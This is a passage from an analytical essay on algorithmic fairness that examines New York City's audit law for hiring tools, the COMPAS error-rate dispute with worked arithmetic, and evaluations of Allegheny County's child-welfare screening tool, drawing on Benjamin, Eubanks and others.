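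Luchs makes a different objection, that Benjamin complains of the mystique around computer code but doesn't explain how the code works, so her readers don't learn what a redesigned system would look like, apart from its involving the community. Luchs wants to know what happens when a program classifies someone, who picked the categories, and what it means to reform a technique whose whole function is to discriminate, in the sense of telling things apart. Luchs points to later work by Wendy Chun on homophily, the assumption that similar people belong together. Programs that sort by similarity tend to produce segregated groups online, and a designer could try starting from difference instead.

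That objection applies more strongly to some remedies than to others. Researchers needed access to the hospital program's inputs and target to discover that the problem was its use of cost. But the St Paul coalition defeated a tool before it was built, when there was no system to inspect.

### New York tries the audit

Benjamin recommends audits but warns that the hunt for more data on injustice can become "a barrier to acting on what we already know". New York City has tried requiring audits. Its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers automated tools that help employers choose whom to hire or promote. In *Artificially Inevitable* (2026), the New York City Public Advocate calls it the first law of its kind in the nation. An employer must get the tool independently audited every year for unequal results by race and sex, post a summary online, and tell candidates that it is using the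 tool. Fines run up to $1,500 per violation per day.

The auditor works out an "impact ratio" for each group:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. American regulators have long treated anything lower as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so it doesn't stop an employer from publishing a very low one and continuing to use the tool.

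Few employers publish anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students look up 391 employers as if they were applying for jobs. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Wright and colleagues explain that these counts don't show how many employers broke the law, because it applies only if the tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the tool's output is the sole factor, outweighs every other factor, or overrides a conclusion reached another way. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet this test, so two firms could use identical software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring meetings. An employer without a posted audit may have no such tool, may not know about the law, or may have seen its results and chosen not to publish them. Wright and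 colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance".

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. In 53 per cent of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier finding by Wright and colleagues that 96 per cent of ratios were above 0.8. The reports Wright and colleagues studied contained about 30 ratios each, so a 4 per cent failure rate means roughly one ratio below 0.8 per report.

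Missing data is the more serious trouble. In 83 per cent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the calculation leaves those people out. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much they could matter. Suppose a group has n known applicants, of whom s got through, and x more applicants are of unknown background. If all x belonged to the group, its true selection rate would lie between two limits:

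s/(n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x)/(n + x)

In an invented example, 45 of 100 applicants known to be Black were selected and the most selected group's rate was 50 per cent, so the published ratio is a healthy 0.9. If there were also 50 applicants of unknown race, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.6 to about 1.27. On this method, 70 per cent of the published ratios could actually be below 0.8, though the researchers grant that the missing people are unlikely all to come from one group. If the unknown applicants have the same mix of race and sex as the known ones, the figure drops to 28 per cent. That is probably the fairer figure to quote, and it is still bad for an exercise meant to reassure people.

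Some audits could not have found bias because the auditors used a random number generator to score made-up applicants. The law allows auditors to use test data when there are too few real records. It also lets employers rely on pooled records from other companies that use the same tool, so a firm can post an audit with little or no data on its own hiring. One vendor still announced that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases".

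Enforcement has also been weak. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies on complaints, and applicants who never hear about a tool are unlikely to complain about it. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called the department's enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline with test complaints, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department. The department had found one problem in 32 posted audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department has agreed to most of the recommendations, including better handling of complaints.

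The department also has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission with a reputation for aggressive enforcement. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a larger budget, more staff and a new research division, and the law firm advises its clients to list their automated hiring tools. More staff could catch faults like the earlier 17. The department could presumably also tighten the definition of "substantially", which is in its own rules, but a pass mark would need new legislation.

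For now, employers face consequences for a bad ratio only under other anti-discrimination laws. Federal law allows claims over "disparate impact", where a practice disproportionately excludes one group even though nobody intended it. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the federal agency that enforces this protection, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the Trump administration is attacking it. She says that any hiring screen should be judged by whether it measures what the job requires, which Local Law 144 does not require anyone to check. A tool could select men and women at equal rates and still be bad at identifying qualified candidates.

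So New York has tried a weak version of what O'Neil wants, in which the employer decides whether the law applies and no audit result counts as a failure. Its record is evidence against disclosure without enforcement more than against auditing, since the hospital study was also an audit, done by researchers who had the full records and no client to please. The law also does little for people who want to refuse the algorithm. Employers must tell candidates how to request another way of applying, but they don't have to provide one unless another law requires it, so for most people refusing the algorithm means not applying for the job.

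### The authors in 2025 and 2026

A search in December 2026 found no statement on remedies from the past two years by O'Neil, Eubanks or Browne. Noble was the guest on *Is A.I. Going to Murder Us?* (Harriot, 2026). Harriot, the host, introduced the programme by asking whether artificial intelligence is a bigger threat than capitalism, white supremacy or authoritarianism, and suggested that "we might not have to choose". The search found no recent remedy in Noble's own words.

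Benjamin lectured at the Singapore Writers Festival on 22 November 2026. In *American scholar Ruha Benjamin on seeding a new reality with AI*, Ong (2026) reports her argument that films about murderous machines and Silicon Valley's promises of utopia both mistakenly treat technology as "propelled by a will of its own". She said this belief serves the people who run the big companies, because it persuades everyone else that they have no power to question AI. Her remedy was imagination, beginning with education, which she had named in 2019 as her own main line of work.

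Luchs had objected that Benjamin's habit of calling every machine a "robot" made technology look like an independent agent, contrary to her own stated view. Benjamin's lecture in Washington on 10 September 2026 partly answers that objection. According to UCC Media Justice Ministry's *Unlearn, imagine, build anew* (2026), her central argument was that the people and companies behind the screen are responsible for AI's harms.

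In Washington she also talked about local campaigns against data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, and cited research showing that two out of three targeted projects had been blocked or delayed. That figure counts delays as well as defeats, and a company may be able to wait out a delay or build somewhere else. Still, it suggests that the tactics used in St Paul can work against a much larger opponent, at least where the company needs local permission to build. Residents can fight a data centre without knowing anything about the models inside it, but blocking one doesn't help an applicant whom a hiring program has already rejected.

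## How do researchers on algorithmic fairness use the five books, and what do they dispute?

Algorithmic fairness is a field, mostly within computer science, whose researchers define unequal treatment by automated decisions mathematically, test for it and try to reduce it. Some of these researchers and the field's critics cite the five books as evidence that harm exists. Others take theory from the books or use them to argue that fairness requires more than equal error rates. One paper for each use can show how it works, but not how common it is.

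In *Algorithmic Reparation* (2021), Davis, Williams and Yang cite all five. They cite Benjamin, Noble and O'Neil to support the statement that machine learning reproduces inequality, and Eubanks on how algorithms make decisions look objective and leave people no way to undo them. They cite Browne only for broad remarks about technology following existing power, without mentioning ledgers or lanterns. The paper claims that unequal outcomes occur "consistently", but the books can't support that word because their authors chose telling cases and did not sample.

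*Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), which Hanna, Denton and colleagues wrote at Google, makes more use of Benjamin. It uses in its argument the idea, from Benjamin and Chun, that race is a technology. It cites Browne and Noble once, together, and doesn't mention O'Neil or Eubanks.

Most fairness tests need data on each person's race, which researchers usually treat as a fixed fact. Hanna and colleagues traced the race labels used in the field's best-known dispute, over the reoffending score COMPAS. The labels came from a Florida sheriff's office, which counted "Hispanic" as a race, although the US Census treats it as an ethnicity. One of the journalists who had analysed the data told them he did not know how the county had classified people.

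"Race" could have meant several things there: the identity a person would give freely, the box they tick on a form, the race a stranger would assign them, the race they think strangers assign them, or physical features such as skin colour. These can differ for the same person, and they suit different questions. Someone studying racial profiling needs to know what race the police officer saw, while someone studying voting needs to know how voters see themselves. Hanna and colleagues also cite research in which people who had lost a job or gone to prison became more likely to "darken" themselves in surveys, which means inequality can change the variable researchers use to measure it.

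An earlier proposal would drop the official categories and have a program find "race-like" groups from patterns of segregation. Hanna and colleagues object that people would still read the new groups as races, as customers of ancestry tests already do with their results. Benjamin's idea helps to decide this question of method because it draws attention to how people will use a category.

Hanna and colleagues also want researchers to study racism rather than race. Their example is a survey of 13 places with predictive policing. In nine of them, the software took in data from periods when the police were under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices. This finding is good support for Benjamin's account of predictive policing, and it didn't require comparing the software's outputs by race. But Hanna and colleagues don't rerun a fairness test with a different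 measure of race, so they leave open how much the COMPAS results would change.

The third use is in Green's *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022). Green cites Eubanks's book, a blog post by O'Neil and a later article that Noble co-wrote, but neither Browne nor Benjamin. His argument is still the closest of the three to Benjamin's, and it starts from arithmetic that the five books mostly don't use.

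### COMPAS and the arithmetic of errors

Judges in many American courts see a score from the COMPAS software when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. In 2016 *Machine Bias*, an investigation by Angwin, Larson and colleagues for ProPublica, reported that the software was biased against Black people. Among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who were not arrested again within two years, COMPAS had wrongly labelled Black defendants high risk 1.9 times as often as White ones.

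Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a "high risk" label meant about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Both findings were correct. They correspond to two definitions of fairness, which Green sets out:

- *Separation* requires every group to have the same false positive rate (the share of people who won't reoffend but whom the tool flags) and the same false negative rate (the share of reoffenders it misses).
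- *Sufficiency* requires a given score or label to mean the same probability of reoffending in every group.

No tool can satisfy both, except in rare circumstances. In an invented example, groups A and B each have 1,000 people, of whom 500 in A and 200 in B will reoffend. In both groups, 60 per cent of the people the tool flags go on to reoffend, and the tool misses 40 per cent of reoffenders.

| | Group A | Group B |
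|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged, and will reoffend | 300 | 120 |
| Flagged, but won't reoffend | 200 | 80 |
| Won't reoffend, in total | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 80/800 = 10% |

A harmless person in group A is four times as likely to get the label as a harmless person in group B, although a flag is equally reliable in both. In general, if p is the share of a group that reoffends, v the share of flagged people who reoffend and m the share of reoffenders the tool misses, then

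false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

If v and m are the same in both groups, the rates can match only if p is also the same or the tool never flags anyone wrongly.

A court could require a false positive rate of 10 per cent in both groups and also require 60 per cent of flags to be right. The tool could then flag only 125 people in group A, 50 of them wrongly. It would correctly flag 75 of the group's 500 reoffenders and miss the other 85 per cent.

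The legal scholar Aziz Huq argues that Benjamin's treatment of COMPAS leaves out this conflict and the harm done by false negatives. The first complaint is hard to answer, because a reader who knows only that COMPAS wrongly flags more Black defendants will assume that a better-made tool would not. Mathematically, greater accuracy won't fix the problem unless the tool is perfect. The second complaint matters because some of those 425 people will hurt someone. Huq isn't neutral, since he co-wrote one of the papers that Green lists among the defences of COMPAS, but that doesn't affect the arithmetic.

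Critics of COMPAS sometimes conflate the two definitions. ProPublica found a difference in error rates, but *Algorithmic Reparation* says it found that Black defendants reoffended less often than the algorithm predicted. That result would violate sufficiency, which COMPAS satisfies.

### Changing what surrounds the decision

Green doesn't mention Huq, but his paper contains a reply. He accepts the mathematics but argues that the conflict seems inescapable only when a single decision is considered in isolation. He traces the conflict to what happens before and after that decision. Past and present discrimination has left Black defendants with a higher average risk of reoffending, and the law then punishes people for being high risk by jailing them before trial.

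In his best argument, he imagines a perfect tool. In the example above, it would flag exactly 500 people in group A and 200 in group B. Because it would make no errors, it would satisfy both definitions of fairness, but the court would still jail two and a half times as many people from group A. If group A's higher rate is a product of injustice, the court has punished people in that group for that injustice, even though the tool counts as fair.

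Green calls the usual approach "formal" fairness and his alternative "substantive" fairness. He would have reformers first ask whether a disparity reflects a social hierarchy and whether the decision makes it worse. If so, they should look for changes to make before or after the decision, and only then ask whether an algorithm could help. For bail, the earlier changes include better access to education, welfare and housing, all of which reduce crime. After the decision, courts could detain fewer people and offer support to high-risk defendants. Green notes that several places stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies without a rise in reoffending. An algorithm might help by clearing old criminal records. His argument is close to Benjamin's complaint that fixing the hospital algorithm narrows people's attention, but he has turned it into a procedure that an official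 could follow.

This is only a partial reply to Huq. A judge deciding a case today can't wait for better housing, and as long as she can detain anyone, she has to trade one kind of error against the other. Green makes a more useful point about false negatives in a footnote, citing research that found pretrial detention prevents some crime in the short term but makes defendants more likely to offend later, with no net effect on future crime. If that holds generally, releasing the 425 does less harm than it seems to.

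Green also disagrees with some other critics about why reoffending rates differ. *Algorithmic Reparation* blames racist policing for "creating (not just reflecting)" the different rates. COMPAS's accuracy is measured by later arrests, so if the police arrest Black people more readily, the tool could pass the sufficiency test on arrests and fail it on actual crime, much as the hospital program passed on cost and failed on illness. Green agrees that arrest data are skewed but argues that there is still a real difference, caused by oppression. His position is the more robust of the two because it doesn't depend on the data being skewed.

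Davis, Williams and Yang want to give up fairness as a goal and use algorithms to make amends. Their example is a recruitment tool that Amazon built in 2014 and designed to ignore sex. It was trained on ten years of mostly male hires and marked down applicants with degrees from women's colleges, and Amazon eventually dropped it. A reparative version would record gender and raise the scores of women, trans and non-binary applicants. A reparative version of COMPAS could use a higher threshold for classifying Black defendants as high risk.

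A higher threshold for Black defendants would wrongly flag fewer of them and miss more who reoffend, so the trade-off remains, but the choice is now made openly. The law is a bigger obstacle. Green points out that explicitly setting a higher threshold for Black defendants would in many cases be illegal discrimination, and *Algorithmic Reparation* concedes that its proposals face legal barriers and a public backlash. Both arguments have since grown into books. Davis and Williams's *The Injustice of Fairness* (2026) makes the case for redress at length, and Green's *Algorithmic Realism* (2026) offers data scientists a practical guide to working for social justice.

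### The Allegheny screening tool

Researchers have since measured Eubanks's third case, the Pittsburgh model, more directly than most of the examples in the five books. Allegheny County has used its Family Screening Tool since August 2016. When somebody phones the county's hotline about possible neglect, the software gives the child a score from 1 to 20, and a worker decides whether to investigate. According to the Pulitzer Center, the score draws on records that include births, Medicaid, drug treatment, mental health, jail and probation. The county does not use the score for reports of physical or sexual abuse, because Pennsylvania requires it to investigate all of those.

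Eubanks argues that the tool confuses being poor with being a bad parent. The worry is reasonable, because the calls it scores are about things like unsafe housing and poor supervision, which sometimes result from poverty, as the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) reported. The tool also relies largely on records from public services. A family that pays for a private therapist appears in them less than one that uses Medicaid, so asking for help can raise a family's score.

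The outcome the tool predicts is also a proxy. Allegheny County DHS (2024), the county's human services department, describes it as the chance that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years, but the department's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, calls it "the likelihood of a child experiencing harm". The two differ because removal depends partly on whom the agency investigates and what its workers think of the home. A model trained on removals will therefore learn the habits of the agency and its workers along with the real dangers.

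The county says the tool gives workers information they would otherwise lack. Erin Dalton, who runs the department, says in NCJA's *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle* that nobody should have to make some 15,000 of these decisions a year with "incredibly imperfect information". Workers can override the score. Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology led the team that built the tool and helped the county introduce it. The county also cites an independent ethical review, which judged the tool appropriate, mainly because it was more accurate than what came before. But better accuracy doesn't answer Eubanks's charge, because a tool can be very good at predicting which poor families the authorities will break up.

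Most of the measurement has concerned race. The county commissioned Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford University to compare about 31,000 children reported before the tool existed, mainly in 2015 and the first half of 2016, with about 20,000 reported between October 2019 and March 2021. They used abuse reports, where the tool has no role, as a comparison. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024) presents the results alongside two other studies. Rittenhouse and colleagues used Allegheny data with a different method, and Mills and colleagues ran a randomised trial of a similar tool in a Colorado county.

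| Share of the Black–White gap that disappeared | Stanford evaluation | Rittenhouse and colleagues | Colorado trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigations | 32% (not significant) | 46% | 50% |
| Cases opened | 92% | 91% | – |
| Removals from home | 100% within 6 months (not significant) | 73% within 3 months | – |

The county calls the agreement "striking", and the figures do all point in the same direction. But chance could explain two of them, including the largest, the complete disappearance of the gap in removals. The 92 per cent reduction in the gap for opened cases is stronger evidence, because the same gap closed by only 15 per cent among abuse reports. Even so, the Stanford comparison covers more than six years, a period that included other policy changes and the first year of the pandemic. The county had also updated the tool by then, so the evaluation tested a later version than the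 one Eubanks wrote about.

A randomised trial avoids most of these problems. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment on a child-protection tool, found that the tool reduced investigations of Black children by 13 percentage points. Racial equality improved among low-risk children, where workers had been investigating Black families more than the risk seemed to warrant. The estimates are imprecise, and the researchers want to see whether the result holds in places with different families and staff.

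Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) seem to contradict all this in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. They found that workers reduced the racial disparities in decisions below what the Allegheny tool would have produced on its own. When the county sent them an updated dataset in April 2022, they reran every quantitative analysis, and the main findings held.

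The two sets of results can both be true because the studies made different comparisons. Stapleton and colleagues compared workers who had the tool with the tool alone, though nobody uses it that way. The other studies compared workers who had the tool with workers who didn't. A worker might leave a Black family alone because of a low score but discount a high score based on old records. The resulting decisions would be fairer than those made by either the worker or the software alone.

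Another possible explanation is that the risk score is too high for Black children in general. The Stanford evaluation would miss this because it adjusted for the score, comparing the treatment of Black and White children with similar scores. This is the same problem as in the hospital case, and researchers could test for it by checking the scores against a measure of harm that doesn't depend on the agency's own decisions. The Colorado trial did look at hospital visits, and the county reports that the racial gap in hospitalisation shrank by 56 per cent, which is some reassurance about tools of this kind.

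Researchers have studied how far workers follow algorithmic risk scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), an analysis of a child-welfare tool, found no racial difference in workers' willingness to follow recommendations that would compound past injustice. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman (2026) used verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they ignored middling scores but paid attention to very high or very low ones. When caseworkers disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm gave too much weight to a family's history and had no information about its circumstances, and they seldom changed their decision to match the score. They did not object in principle to using the algorithm. Their complaint about history is much the same as Eubanks's, though she might have expected the software to overrule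 them.

The county still uses the tool and has advised other places that are considering one. Its table of results covers the gap between Black and White children but not the gap between poor and better-off families, so Eubanks's actual charge remains largely untested.
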